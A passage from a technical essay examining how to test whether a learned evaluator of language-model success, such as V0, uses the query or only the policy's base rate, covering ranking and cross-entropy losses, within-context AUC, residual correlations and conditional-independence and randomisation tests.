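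The experiment also suggests that V0 works out a problem's difficulty mainly from the policy's record. If V0's trained adapter had learned which problems are hard for language models in general, V0 could rank problems with hardly any record, as the reward model does with none. But with 32 results, its AUC is near chance. A policy's record mostly shows that it solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones, which is true of other policies too, so V0 could rely on the record without learning what is peculiar to that policy.

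### A loss that ignores the base rate

Zhang and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce a base-rate predictor, so they added a loss that gives no credit for base rates. V0 produces a score s(x, C), which can be any number, and turns it into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The new loss uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests in which the chance that one item beats another is σ of the difference between their scores. Take a problem x⁺ that a policy solved and a problem x⁻ that the same policy failed. The loss for this pair is

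L_rank = −log₂ σ(s(x⁺, C) − s(x⁻, C)).

It is small when the solved problem has a much higher score than the failed one. Now add a term b(C), which depends only on the context, to every score. The difference becomes

[s(x⁺, C) + b(C)] − [s(x⁻, C) + b(C)] = s(x⁺, C) − s(x⁻, C).

The term cancels, so neither the loss nor its gradient changes. For a base-rate predictor, the difference is always zero and the loss is always 1 bit, the same as for an evaluator that outputs a constant, so learning base rates doesn't reduce this loss.

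The calculation shows that the loss does not depend on b(C), so minimizing it doesn't push b(C) towards zero, the true base rate or any other value. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as removing the context bias. People who fit Bradley–Terry models routinely deal with the same indeterminacy. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the model depends only on differences between scores, so the scores need an extra constraint, such as a sum of zero, before they have definite values.

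In the running example, the full conditional gives S 0.7 on algebra and 0.9 on geometry. Since b(C) is undetermined, subtracting 3 from both of S's scores leaves the ranking loss unchanged, but it lowers the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.31. The evaluator would then rate W, at 0.4, as much better than S at algebra.

V0's training therefore combines the two losses, with a weight of 0.25 on the ranking loss and 0.75 on cross-entropy. Unlike the ranking loss, cross-entropy depends on b(C). For a given set of differences within a context, it is lowest when the average prediction equals the base rate, so the combined loss trains V0 to match base rates. This is sensible because base rates are legitimate evidence, but it means that V0's training never discouraged the use of the context. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that V0's successor kept the same weights.

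This problem had also arisen in advertising. Sheng, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* that a ranking loss improves the order of advertisements, but its scores no longer correspond to click probabilities. Adding cross-entropy helps, but a single score must then both rank the advertisements and predict clicks. Their model gives each advertisement two scores, one for a click and one for no click. The difference between these scores determines the click probability, while the ranking part of the loss compares each score with the corresponding scores of other advertisements in the same context. They report improvements in both ranking and calibration, and a 4.4% rise in the click rate in a live test at Alibaba.

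### Did cross-entropy produce the shortcut?

Zhang and colleagues trained V0 with different losses and compared the results.

| Training loss | Within-context AUC | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.686 | 0.783 |
| Ranking within contexts alone | 0.578 | 0.611 |
| Ranking within and between contexts | 0.621 | 0.848 |
| Cross-entropy and ranking within contexts | 0.705 | 0.839 |

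The AUC in the first row is 0.686, but it would be near 0.5 if cross-entropy had led V0 to the shortcut. Adding the ranking loss raises it by only 0.019, and the table does not show how much the scores vary between training runs. The choice of adapter makes a much larger difference, with AUCs from 0.585 to 0.705.

Another comparison strengthens the case against the ranking loss. When Zhang and colleagues removed the adapter and left the other two components frozen, which apparently leaves nothing to train, the AUC was 0.621. Training on cross-entropy alone raised V0's AUC above that figure, while training on the within-context ranking loss alone lowered it, even though that loss is meant to improve ranking within a context. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to overfitting.

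Within-context ranking has a low pairwise accuracy, 0.611, as expected if nothing in the loss determines b(C). When the pairs also include cases from different contexts, b(C) no longer cancels, so the loss rewards knowledge of which policy is stronger, and pairwise accuracy reaches 0.848, the highest in the table. The Bradley–Terry model permits comparisons across contexts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt when training a reward model, and shows that comparing across prompts can improve the labels.

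Adding the within-context ranking loss to cross-entropy raised pairwise accuracy by 0.056, almost three times its effect on AUC. This is harder to explain, because the ranking loss doesn't measure differences between contexts. Some of the benefit may have come from easier training. In *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2024) added a ranking loss to cross-entropy in a model that predicts clicks, and cross-entropy then fell faster and further, even on the training data. Their explanation is that the ranking loss corrects the scores of unclicked advertisements more strongly than cross-entropy does. The correction from cross-entropy equals the predicted probability of a click, which is tiny when clicks are rare.

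V0's training labels were balanced, so this mechanism probably contributed little. But the result shows that a combined loss can outperform cross-entropy without removing any shortcut.

However, the comparison of losses doesn't fairly test the strongest form of Zhang and colleagues' fear. If they balanced the labels within each checkpoint, as their description of the data suggests, the training labels contained no base-rate shortcut for an evaluator to learn with cross-entropy. To settle the question, they would have to train on unbalanced labels with cross-entropy alone and measure the within-context AUC.

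The ranking loss also has a shortcut, because an evaluator can reduce it by learning which queries are easy on average without learning how systems differ. In the running example, a predictor that gives algebra the same advantage over geometry for both systems can lower the average ranking loss from 1 bit to 0.969. Reaching the lowest possible value, 0.617, requires a different order for each system. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about cross-entropy and the base rate, with query and context exchanged.

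### Does an AUC above 0.5 show an interaction?

Zhang and colleagues write that any gain in within-context AUC above 0.5 comes "exclusively" from the interaction term, by which they mean I(Y; X | C), the information that the query adds once the context is known. In that sense the claim is correct, because only the query varies within a context. But this quantity also includes the average difficulty of each query, which is the same for every system. The claim is false if "interaction" has its usual meaning, which is the part of the outcome that depends on the particular pairing of query and context.

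The additive predictor is a counterexample. It rates algebra above geometry for both systems. All of W's successes are in algebra, while 62.5% of its failures are in geometry and 37.5% in algebra. A random success therefore scores higher than a random failure 62.5% of the time and ties otherwise, which gives an AUC of 0.625 + 0.375 / 2 = 0.8125. This order is wrong for S, where the AUC is 0.344, so the average AUC is 0.578. The full conditional has an AUC of 0.8125 for W and 0.656 for S, an average of 0.734.

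So a predictor that omits the interaction by construction still has an AUC of 0.578, clearly above 0.5. It also has perfect pairwise accuracy, since it gives S the higher score on both types of problem. It ranks all of the strong system's algebra problems above all of its geometry problems, which is the wrong order, yet it would look like a weaker version of the full conditional under the rule that a good evaluator does well on both measures. The query-only predictor, which has no information about the system, has the same AUC.

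The gain in AUC is also not proportional to the information the query contributes, as Zhang and colleagues write. For the full conditional, the query contributes 0.236 bits for W and 0.047 bits for S, a ratio of five to one, but the gains in AUC are 0.3125 and 0.156, a ratio of two to one.

Their own results include a real case of the same kind. The reward model scored each problem without knowing which policy would attempt it, so its within-context AUC of between 0.539 and 0.693 can only come from the general difficulty of the problems. It was trained to score answers to mathematics problems, but Zhang and colleagues gave it only the problems, so a model trained to predict difficulty would probably do better. On problems that were not in its training data, V0's AUC for the 7-billion-parameter policy is also 0.693, although the test sets differ and V0 is further ahead of the reward model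 for the other two policies.

Difficulty seems to be largely shared between language models. Xiao and colleagues trained one evaluator on the results of eight models and others on the results of a single model. When none of the evaluators could see the answers, the one trained on all eight models was about two percentage points more accurate, which they take as a sign that models tend to get the same questions right. They also tested an evaluator that sees the question and the chosen answer letter, with and without the name of the model being judged. Removing the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, but AUC only from 0.852 to 0.847. This evaluator could often judge whether the answer was right, so the result doesn't measure shared difficulty alone, but it does show that an evaluator can reach a high AUC without being told which model it is judging.

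The more the systems agree about which queries are hard, the less we can learn about the interaction from an AUC. If S solved 90% of algebra problems and 70% of geometry problems, instead of the reverse, the additive predictor would rank the two subjects correctly for both systems, so its within-context AUC would equal the full conditional's.

In practice, the score of the full conditional is unknown. In the running example, no evaluator can score above 0.734, because the outcome of each attempt is partly random. V0's labels combine ten attempts at each problem, so they are less random and allow higher scores. A tester who sees an AUC of 0.7 therefore cannot tell whether the evaluator is nearly perfect or has learned only average difficulty.

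### Pairs that reverse

A more direct measure would use pairs of queries where one system does better on query 1 than on query 2 and another system does the opposite. The tester would ask the evaluator which query each system does better on, and count the share of correct answers.

In the running example, any algebra problem and any geometry problem form a reversal pair. The full conditional gets both orders right. The additive and query-only predictors give the same order for both systems, so each gets exactly one right and scores 0.5. The base-rate predictor gives only ties, which also score 0.5. An evaluator that adds a term for the system to a term for the query and then converts the sum to a probability can't score above 0.5 on reversal pairs either, because the conversion doesn't change the order.

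V0 doesn't report such a measure, but its data would allow one, since each checkpoint attempted each problem ten times. The best pairs would come from checkpoints of different models, because neighbouring checkpoints of the same model rarely differ much.

The main difficulty is noise. When a system solves a problem about half the time, the difference between two success rates, each based on ten attempts, has a standard error of 0.22. If two problems are equally hard for both systems, chance decides their order for each system, and half of the pairs without ties will look like reversals. A tester should therefore select the pairs with one set of attempts and confirm them with another.

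The measure also misses interactions that are too weak to reverse an order. If S solved 90% of algebra and 70% of geometry, its advantage over W would be 0.5 for algebra and 0.7 for geometry. A router with a limited budget for S would need to use that difference, but the order wouldn't reverse because both systems would still do better on algebra than on geometry.

### Correlations between the errors and the averages

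For their other check, Zhang and colleagues define the evaluator's error as the prediction minus the outcome, ŷ − y, and compute two rank correlations. A rank correlation uses each value's position in the sorted list instead of the value itself, and ranges from −1 to 1. The context residual correlates the error with the policy's base rate, μ(C). The query residual correlates the error with the query's difficulty, measured as the average success rate over all the policies that attempted the query.

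They reason that an ideal prediction has one part that depends on these two averages and another for the interaction. If an evaluator has used the averages properly, its errors should not correlate with either one. When both correlations are near zero, they conclude that the remaining errors are random noise and that the evaluator has moved from shortcut learning to "robust causal reasoning".

A chart of the two correlations during training shows both approaching zero for V0, but not for a version that also trained TabPFN, the component that makes the final prediction. That version had a within-context AUC of 0.594, compared with 0.705 for V0, so the check distinguished the better evaluator from the worse one.

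The context residual can't reveal a base-rate predictor. Such a predictor outputs the average outcome in each context, so its average error is zero in every context, however much the query affects the outcome. The context residual only tests whether an evaluator has learned the base rates correctly.

The outcome here is each system's success rate on a type of problem. Applying the definitions to the running example gives the following correlations, none of which appears in V0.

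| Predictor | Context residual | Query residual |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0 | −0.45 |
| Query-only | −0.89 | 0 |
| Additive | 0 | 0 |
| Full conditional | no errors | no errors |

Each residual detects the omission of one average. The query residual detects the base-rate predictor because that predictor underestimates W by 0.2 on algebra, the easier type on average, and overestimates W by 0.2 on geometry. Its errors for S are in the opposite direction but half as large, so they don't cancel the pattern. The context residual detects the query-only predictor, which overestimates W and underestimates S.

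The additive predictor passes both tests. Its only errors come from the interaction it omits, and they aren't random, even though they cancel when averaged over problem types or over systems.

Even the base-rate predictor passes if average difficulty doesn't vary. Suppose S solved 60% of algebra problems and all geometry problems. Both types would then have an average success rate of 0.5, so the errors couldn't correlate with difficulty. The base-rate predictor would still be wrong by 0.2 in every case.

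Computing the query residual separately for each system would help. In the running example, the errors of both the additive predictor and the base-rate predictor have a correlation with average difficulty of −1 for W and +1 for S. The pooled figure hides this because the two systems have opposite signs. A tester could also compare average errors for each topic within each system, which would work even when the topics are equally hard on average. But this comparison only reveals interactions with features the tester has thought to examine.

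The type of label also matters. Zhang and colleagues call y the ground-truth label, which could mean the success rate over ten attempts or just 1 or 0. With 1s and 0s, the base-rate predictor's context residual in the running example is about −0.26, although the ordinary correlation between its errors and μ(C) is still exactly zero. For W, the predictor outputs 0.2, so it makes many overestimates of 0.2 and a few underestimates of 0.8. For S, the pattern is reversed. The average error is zero for both systems, but ranking the errors discards their sizes, and W's errors rank higher on average.

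With binary labels, a rank correlation away from zero doesn't show that an evaluator has a fault. The base-rate predictor gets −0.26, but the full conditional, which makes the best possible predictions, gets −0.25. Their query residuals are just as close, at −0.12 and −0.13 respectively. A tester who has only one attempt per query should use the ordinary correlation or compare average errors between groups.

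The query residual has another bias when few systems have attempted a query, because the average success rate on the query includes the outcome that the evaluator predicts. A lucky success raises the measured ease of the query and also makes the error more negative, so the two correlate negatively even for a perfect evaluator. The effect is small with hundreds of checkpoints, as in V0, but with three or four systems the tester should exclude the outcome being predicted from the average.

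V0.5, the successor to V0, checks its predictions one query at a time during reinforcement learning. It compares the predicted success rate with the result of four new attempts. If they differ by no more than 0.25, it treats the prediction as reliable. Otherwise, it gives more weight to the attempts and may request more. Zhang, Sun and colleagues designed this check for a different purpose, which was to limit the damage from bad predictions, particularly on unfamiliar problems.

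It would be a weak test for base-rate predictors. In the running example, the base-rate predictor would pass on 77% of problems and the full conditional on 83%. Four attempts are too few to show that W's chance of solving an algebra problem is 0.4 rather than 0.2, but the average over a few hundred algebra problems would show it clearly.

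## Can a conditional-independence test decide?

An evaluator can get a within-context AUC above 0.5 by luck, especially on a small test set. A statistical test limits how often the tester mistakes such luck for a real relationship. The tester starts from a null hypothesis, for example that scores and outcomes are unrelated within each context, and rejects it if the data would be very unlikely were it true. The usual limit is to reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

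A conditional-independence test is easy to run when there are few contexts and each one occurs many times, but no such test works without further assumptions when every context is different. In both cases, the result depends on which variables the tester compares, and it is easy to test one hypothesis and draw a conclusion about another.

### Four hypotheses

Let Ŷ be the evaluator's score, and let ⊥ mean "is independent of". Four hypotheses are easy to confuse.

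| Name | Hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Y ⊥ X \| C | The query contains information about the outcome that the context lacks |
| No use | Ŷ ⊥ X \| C | The score changes with the query |
| No benefit | Y ⊥ Ŷ \| C | The score contains information about the outcome that the context lacks |
| No remainder | Y ⊥ X \| Ŷ, C | The query contains information that the score and context together lack |

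"No signal" is a claim about the data alone, and "no use" about the evaluator alone. Refuting "no use" takes hardly any statistics. Most evaluators always give the same score to the same input, so two queries that get different scores in the same context are enough. Those scores could be as close as 0.2000 and 0.2001, so rejecting "no use" shows little.

"No benefit" is the most useful of the four because rejecting it also refutes "no signal" and "no use". The evaluator computes its score from the query and the context, so if the query contains no extra information about the outcome, the score can't either.

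In the running example, "no signal" is false, because the weak system W and the strong system S both do better on one type of problem than on the other. Whether the other hypotheses are true depends on the evaluator. The last row of the next table shows a new predictor, which adds a little to the base rate for problems with a long text, although length is unrelated to type or success.

| Predictor | No use | No benefit | No remainder |
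|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | true | true | false |
| Query-only | false | false | true |
| Additive | false | false | true |
| Full conditional | false | false | true |
| Base rate plus text length | false | true | false |

The additive predictor leaves no remainder even though it puts S's problems in the wrong order. Its scores differ between algebra and geometry, so anyone who knows the system and the score can work out the type of problem, and nothing else about the problem matters here. Whether a score leaves a remainder depends on what someone could extract from it, so a score can pass while being badly wrong as a probability.

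A tester shows that an evaluator neglects something in the query by rejecting the hypothesis of "no remainder". Suppose W attempts ten algebra and ten geometry problems and solves four, all in algebra. The base-rate predictor gives all 20 the same score. If the type of problem made no difference, the four successes would be equally likely to fall on any of the 4,845 possible sets of four problems. Only 210 of those sets, or 4.3%, are all algebra, so a tester who had predicted in advance that W would do better at algebra could reject the hypothesis. Good evaluators will often fail this test too, since few of them use everything in the query.

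### Shuffling outcomes within a context

To test "no benefit", the tester groups the cases by context and computes a statistic, such as the average within-context AUC. The tester then shuffles the outcomes among the cases in each context, leaves the scores where they are, and computes the statistic again. If scores and outcomes are unrelated within a context, every arrangement of the outcomes is equally likely, and the real one should not stand out. The p-value is the share of arrangements that do at least as well as the real one:

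p = (number of arrangements with a statistic ≥ the real one) / (number of all arrangements).

A context might have five successes and five failures, with every success scored higher than every failure. Five successes can fall among ten cases in 252 ways, and only one gives a perfect ranking, so p = 1/252, or about 0.004. If a second context with different queries gave the same result, the combined p-value would be 1/63,504.

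With only ten cases, an evaluator has to rank them very well to pass. An AUC of 0.84 gives p = 12/252 = 0.048, while an AUC of 0.80 gives 19/252 = 0.075. Larger groups have too many arrangements to list, so testers draw perhaps 999 at random and count the real one as the thousandth.

The test must shuffle outcomes only within contexts. In the running example, the base-rate predictor has a pooled AUC of 0.80. A tester who shuffled outcomes across both systems would break the link between system and success, get AUCs near 0.5, and conclude that the predictor is highly significant. If the tester shuffles within each system, all the scores in a group are tied, so every arrangement gives a within-system AUC of 0.5 and p = 1.

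The formula counts only arrangements that do as well or better, so it won't detect an evaluator that ranks worse than chance. The additive predictor has an AUC of 0.344 for S, which is also a departure from independence. To detect it, the tester can run the test for each system separately and measure how far the AUC is from 0.5 in either direction.

With 1,000 attempts per system, the additive predictor's average AUC of 0.578 is more than five standard errors above 0.5, so the test will almost certainly reject "no benefit". That rejection, like a high AUC, is not evidence of an interaction.

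The tester also has to decide what counts as one context. Zhang and colleagues draw a new record for each test instance, so V0 almost never receives the same text twice. Even an evaluator that only counted the successes in the record would give the same checkpoint different scores, because the count varies by chance. But the draw doesn't depend on the problem being judged, so this variation is unrelated to success, and the tester can safely group by checkpoint.

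### Checkpoints that share queries

V0's data break another assumption of the simple test, that checkpoints are independent, because neighbouring checkpoints mostly solve the same problems and an evaluator tends to give those problems similar scores each time. If the tester shuffles each of a model's roughly 247 checkpoints separately, the test counts one coincidence as roughly 247 separate pieces of evidence.

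Suppose there are ten problems, and every checkpoint solves the same five. An evaluator that gives each problem an arbitrary fixed score has a 35% chance of an AUC of 0.6 or higher. If its AUC is 0.6 on one checkpoint, it is 0.6 on all 247. A test that shuffles each checkpoint separately would place that result about eight standard errors above chance.

The remedy is to shuffle whole problems, swapping one problem's complete series of outcomes across all checkpoints with another's. This preserves the similarity between checkpoints and, in the example, gives the correct p-value of 0.35.

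The difference matters for V0's published results. The ordinary value model had an AUC of 0.512 for the 4-billion-parameter policy on problems that never appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues had about 200 such problems per checkpoint. If all the results were independent, with equal numbers of successes and failures, 0.512 would be 4.6 standard errors above chance. If each checkpoint had attempted the same 200 problems with the same results, it would be only 0.3 standard errors above. The actual figure is somewhere between these, but we can't calculate it from the published averages. V0's own AUC for this policy, 0.689, is 4.6 standard errors above chance even if the checkpoints' results were identical.

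Shuffling can't distinguish judgement from memory, however, so the tester needs held-out queries here as well.

### When no context occurs twice

A reward model or AI judge may never receive the same conversation or task twice. If the context is the full text, each group contains a single case, so there is nothing to shuffle. The tester then has to compare cases from different contexts, which means assuming something about how similar contexts behave.

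Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that this assumption is unavoidable. Their theorem applies when the tester conditions on a continuous variable, such as a temperature or an exact probability. If a test rejects the null hypothesis at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the hypothesis is true, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the hypothesis is false. A tester could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in twenty. More data doesn't help, and neither does knowing that all the variables lie within fixed limits.

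He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example in which C is a random number, and A and B are each the digit in C's thirtieth decimal place plus separate random noise. A and B have a correlation of 0.89, but they are conditionally independent given C, because anyone who knows C exactly also knows the digit, and A then contains no further information about B. C appears irrelevant to both, and no one would discover the conditional independence without knowing to look at the thirtieth decimal place.

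In an evaluator, A could be the score, B a numerical outcome and C the context. If the score and the outcome both depended on a detail of the context, the score could predict the outcome even among contexts that look alike. A tester would then wrongly conclude that the evaluator had used the query.

The proof constructs such a detail. It starts from any distribution in which the score and the outcome are dependent given the context. The score is cut off after some number of binary digits, and those digits are appended to the far end of the context's binary expansion. The new context is almost the same number as the old one, but the score can be recovered from it, apart from added noise, so the score contains no further information about the outcome. Data from the two distributions look nearly identical, so a test that often rejects conditional independence in the original case must also often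 reject it in the altered case, where it holds.

Shah and Peters show, though, that some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. Testing is still difficult because a valid test must limit false positives for every conditionally independent distribution at once, and a mixture of those distributions can approximate the dependent one arbitrarily closely.

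None of this applies if the context takes only a few values. With two systems, as in the running example, the tester can run an ordinary independence test for each and combine the results. The same approach suits V0's checkpoints, since each has many results. Text contexts that never recur create the same practical problem as continuous ones, even though text isn't mathematically continuous. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) reports that later work extended the impossibility result beyond purely continuous variables.

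The theorem also affects "no remainder" when there are few contexts, because that hypothesis conditions on the evaluator's score. Two problems may never get exactly the same score, so the tester has to treat close scores, such as 0.412 and 0.413, as equivalent.

### Removing the context by regression

Shah and Peters suggest replacing an unknown assumption with a familiar one, which is that a regression can predict well. Their generalised covariance measure uses two regressions. One predicts the evaluator's score from the context, f̂(c), and the other predicts the outcome from the context, ĝ(c), which amounts to estimating the base rate. For each case i, the tester multiplies what the two regressions failed to predict:

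Rᵢ = (ŷᵢ − f̂(cᵢ)) × (yᵢ − ĝ(cᵢ)).

The test statistic is T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R), where n is the number of cases. If score and outcome are independent given the context, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test rejects independence at the 5% level when T is beyond ±1.96. Unlike V0's error check, this test removes the context from both the score and the outcome before comparing them.

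The approximation holds only if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, so a very good regression can compensate for a mediocre one. With 10,000 cases, the product has to be well below 0.0001, which happens, for example, when each regression is typically off by much less than 0.1.

Testing whether the leftovers are completely independent would be too strict. Outcomes vary more when the base rate is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1, and an evaluator's scores might spread out more in the same contexts. The sizes of the leftovers would then be related even if the evaluator had learned nothing about which problems succeed. Shah and Peters use the covariance because it stays at zero in this case.

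But their guarantee also requires the score to vary within a context, and the exact base-rate predictor's score doesn't. Suppose the regressions estimate both the score and the base rate as 0.25 for W and 0.75 for S, instead of 0.2 and 0.8. The product of the squared errors is about 0.000006, far below 1/n for 1,000 cases, so the regressions look accurate enough. Yet T is about 4, and the tester would wrongly conclude that a predictor that never reads the query contains information beyond the context. To avoid this, the tester should first check whether the score ever varies between cases with identical contexts.

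The measure can also miss real dependence, because it averages over contexts. Suppose S solves 60% of algebra and all geometry, while W still solves 40% of algebra and no geometry. An evaluator starts from the base rate, adds 0.05 for algebra and subtracts 0.05 for geometry, whichever system is answering. This helps for W, where the average of R is 0.01, and hurts for S, where it is −0.01. The overall average is zero, so the test cannot detect this dependence however many cases the tester collects. Shuffling outcomes separately for each system would reveal both effects. A weighted version of the measure that counts the two systems with opposite signs would too, but the tester would have to find suitable weights.

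### Why kernel tests raise false alarms

Kernel tests can detect a wider range of relations, including ones that aren't straight lines. They compare all pairs of cases using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. The Kernel-based Conditional Independence test (KCI) also removes the context by regression. It then gives more weight to pairs of cases with similar contexts, so that opposite effects in distant contexts don't cancel. The generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case of KCI with very simple kernels, as He and colleagues show.

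In practice, KCI often finds dependence where there is none. He and colleagues argue that Shah and Peters's theorem doesn't explain this well, because dependence in real data is rarely hidden in the thirtieth decimal place. They trace the problem to errors in the conditional means that the regressions estimate. If the true means were known, a valid kernel test with real power would exist. With estimated means, both regressions can be wrong in the same contexts, which makes their residuals correlated even when score and outcome are independent given the context.

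Collecting more test data makes this worse. The threshold for rejection falls in proportion to 1/n, but if the regressions stay the same, the false correlation does not shrink, so with enough test cases the test will almost certainly reject. Training the regressions on separate data doesn't solve the problem, because they can still make similar mistakes. The regressions have to improve as the test set grows.

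The second difficulty is choosing how similar two contexts must be to count as neighbours. He et al. simulated two variables whose correlation varies with the context and averages zero, much like the example with W and S. The positive and negative correlations cancel if the kernel counts distant contexts as similar, but too few pairs remain if it counts only very close ones. The best setting is somewhere in between and depends on how fast the correlation changes, which the tester doesn't know.

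Choosing the setting that appears to give the most powerful test worked in the simulations when there was a real effect, but it made false alarms more common when the regressions were poor. With 200 training cases, the false-alarm rate rose sharply at some settings, and the search tended to select them because regression errors look most like a signal there. With 1,000 training cases, the rate stayed controlled. In another simulation, the false-alarm rate was 21% when the regressions and the dependence relied on the same feature of the context, and 10% when they relied on different features.

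The test is easier when the evaluator is tested on a few systems with many results each, because the conditional mean of the outcome is then each system's base rate. If the contexts are long texts that never recur, the tester must predict the base rate from the text, which is itself a hard learning problem. Any part of the base rate that the evaluator captures and the tester's regression misses will look like use of the query.

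### Shuffling between similar contexts

Chen and colleagues return to shuffling. In a local permutation test, the tester puts cases with similar contexts into small groups and shuffles within each group. The tester has to form the groups without looking at scores or outcomes. If the contexts in a group were identical, this would be the ordinary test. Because they are only similar, false alarms can exceed the chosen level, and Chen and colleagues prove that the excess is at most

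4 × the sum over groups of (m − 1) × d(score) × d(outcome),

where m is the number of cases in a group and each d is the largest difference between the distributions of that variable for any two contexts in the group. The difference runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Since the two differences are multiplied, a small one makes up for a large one.

For a base-rate predictor, d(score) is 1 whenever two base rates differ, because the scores are then never equal. If a tester uses 100 pairs of contexts with base rates of 0.30 and 0.32, the bound is 4 × 100 × 1 × 0.02 = 8, which is too large to limit a probability. The actual excess is much smaller. Among pairs with one success and one failure, the success belongs to the context with the higher score 52.3% of the time. A test at the 5% level that counts how often this happens would reject about 9%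 of the time with 100 pairs, but about 92% of the time with 10,000 pairs and the same gap, even though the predictor still ignores the query.

More data normally let the tester find closer pairs, which reduces the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that the average mismatch between neighbours disappears as the data grow, at least when the context is a single number, but that this can happen arbitrarily slowly. The tester again has to assume that similar contexts behave similarly, which is hard to guarantee for text. Discussing a baseline that averages the results of the 64 most similar past problems, Zhang and colleagues warn that even the nearest neighbours in an embedding space can be far apart in meaning.

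When the assumption is reasonable, very small groups are enough. In a simple model with weak dependence, pairs achieve 71% of the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test, and groups of six achieve 91%. Large groups gain little more, and in simulations with few cases, the largest groups produced false alarms nearly every time.

This makes the method well suited to testing "no remainder". The evaluator's score is a single number, so the tester can sort one system's problems by score, pair neighbours, and swap the topics within each pair. If the original topics predict success better than the swapped ones, the score misses some information in the query that helps predict success.

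### Assigning the queries at random

All these difficulties come from not knowing how the variables depend on the context. An experimenter who chooses the queries knows one of those relations. *Panning for Gold* (Candès et al., 2016) introduces the conditional randomisation test for when the distribution of X given C is known. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is then testable, because knowing that distribution rules out the hidden relations their proof depends on.

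Suppose each context is a different user's conversation history, and no history occurs twice. For each of 200 histories, the experimenter draws one question at random from a list of 500, sends it to the system with the history, and records whether the answer is correct. The evaluator predicts each result, and the experimenter scores the predictions, for example by squared error.

To find out how well they would match by chance, the experimenter keeps the histories and the recorded outcomes but draws a new question for each history from the same list. The evaluator scores the new questions, and the experimenter compares those scores with the old outcomes. After repeating this 999 times, the experimenter computes

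p = (1 + number of redraws that match at least as well) / 1,000.

The system doesn't have to answer anything again, and 100,000 scores cover every combination of question and history.

If the score contains no information beyond the history, the real questions are one more random draw, and p is valid. This is true however complicated the relation between history and success is, even if it depends on a thirtieth decimal place. An exact base-rate predictor gives the same scores in every redraw, so all of them tie and p = 1. The method needs no regressions and no decision about which histories are similar.

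The test does need the correct distribution of questions given the context. In data from ordinary use, people may send their hardest questions to the system they think is strongest, so the questions depend on the context in an unknown way. The tester must then estimate that dependence, and errors in the estimate can produce false alarms again. Assigning questions at random avoids this problem, but the result applies only to the questions on the list. An evaluator that passes on 500 mathematics problems may still ignore the query when it judges essays.

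### Absence, size and selection

A high p-value is not evidence that an evaluator repeats the base rate. Suppose W attempts five algebra and five geometry problems and solves two, both in algebra. Even this perfect split has a probability of 10/45, or 22%, if the type of problem makes no difference. No evaluator could reach the 5% level on these results, even if it used the query as well as possible. A tester who wants to show that an evaluator barely uses the query needs enough data to rule out larger effects, for example with a confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.52 for the within-context AUC.

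Low p-values mislead in the opposite way. With 10,000 successes and 10,000 failures, all on different problems, an AUC of 0.51 is about 2.4 standard errors above chance, which is statistically significant. But that evaluator would be almost worthless for choosing which problems to train on. The p-value measures only how surprising the result would be if there were no effect, while the AUC measures how large the effect is.

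Selection can bias even a well-designed test. Suppose a system attempts 100 algebra problems and 100 geometry problems and solves half of each, so the type of problem makes no difference to its success rate. Half of its geometry failures are timeouts, and the tester drops these instead of counting them as failures. Geometry is left with 50 successes and 25 failures, a success rate of 67%, while algebra stays at 50%. Any evaluator that can tell geometry from algebra may now appear to predict success. Assigning the problems at random doesn't help, because the tester drops the attempts afterwards.

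The relation appears because whether a case is dropped depends on both the query and the outcome. Filtering on only one of them within a context would not create the relation. For instance, discarding some cases at random to balance successes and failures within each checkpoint could not make an irrelevant query look relevant.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured an effect of this kind in a neighbouring field, where researchers edit a step in a model's written reasoning and check whether the final answer changes as it should. Some analyses include only the problems the model first answered correctly. Pan and Pan show that this filter changes the measured rate of proper responses by exactly the covariance between answering correctly and responding properly to the edit, divided by the share of correct answers.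 For example, if a model answers 80% of problems correctly and responds properly in 90% of those but only 50% of the rest, the rate is 82% across all problems and 90% after filtering.

On 1,000 arithmetic problems, the filter raised the rate for the model GLM-5.3 by 7.4 percentage points, and it raised the rate in all four model deployments that Pan and Pan tested. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3, in the sense that problems with fewer operations tended to do better on both counts. Pan and Pan describe how the filter could create a false link between a model's reliance on its reasoning and its use of shortcuts, but they detected no shortcuts in these runs, so the measured gap is not evidence of that mechanism. They advise scoring every case whenever every result is observable. For an evaluator, that means counting timed-out attempts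 as failures.

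## What happens when the query is removed or swapped?

Besides redrawing the query, as in the randomisation test, testers can remove it in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can train a new predictor that never receives the query, called a content-blind baseline. Its score shows how much of the outcome is predictable from the context alone, so it measures the dataset. They can also blank or replace the query in the input to an already trained evaluator, which measures that evaluator.

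A strong baseline shows that an evaluator could have done well on the data without the query, but not that any particular evaluator did.

### Training a predictor without the query

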